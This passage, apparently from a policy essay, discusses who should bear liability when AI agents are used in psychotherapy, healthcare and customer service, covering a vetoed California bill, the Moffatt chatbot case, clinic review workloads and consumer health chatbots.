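On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, partly because it would have required clinicians to approve even routine screening results. Each additional approval leaves less time for the others, so requiring a signature on everything can make each approval a weaker protection for clients. It would be better to require approval for fewer decisions and specify what the reviewer must look at.

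Putting all the duties on the designer would not work well either. To win a case against the designer, a client may need experts to show how the software failed, which isn't worth doing for a loss of a few hundred dollars. Moffatt's claim was practical because it was against the company that sold the tickets, and the tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked.

The two sides' best arguments are compatible. The organisation that serves the client should answer to her first, because it chose the agent and set the reviewer's workload, and it can recover money from the maker under its contract. The professional should answer personally for decisions made with adequate information, time and authority. When a clinic blames its reviewer, it should have to show that the reviewer had all three.

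Software can record how long a draft was open and whether the physician looked at the transcript. On its own, such a record could make the crumple zone worse, because it would show that the physician spent 90 seconds on the case but not that 50 other cases were waiting. The clinic should therefore have to produce the day's schedule with the record.

A client who brings her own agent has less protection. AB 1979 will treat companies that offer health chatbots to consumers as healthcare providers, but only under California's medical confidentiality law, so the companies won't owe her a doctor's duty of care. If her chatbot lists her medicines and leaves one out, her doctor should still ask what she takes, and can fairly be blamed for not asking. The chatbot's maker should answer for the omission, although the client may have trouble proving it unless she has kept the conversation.
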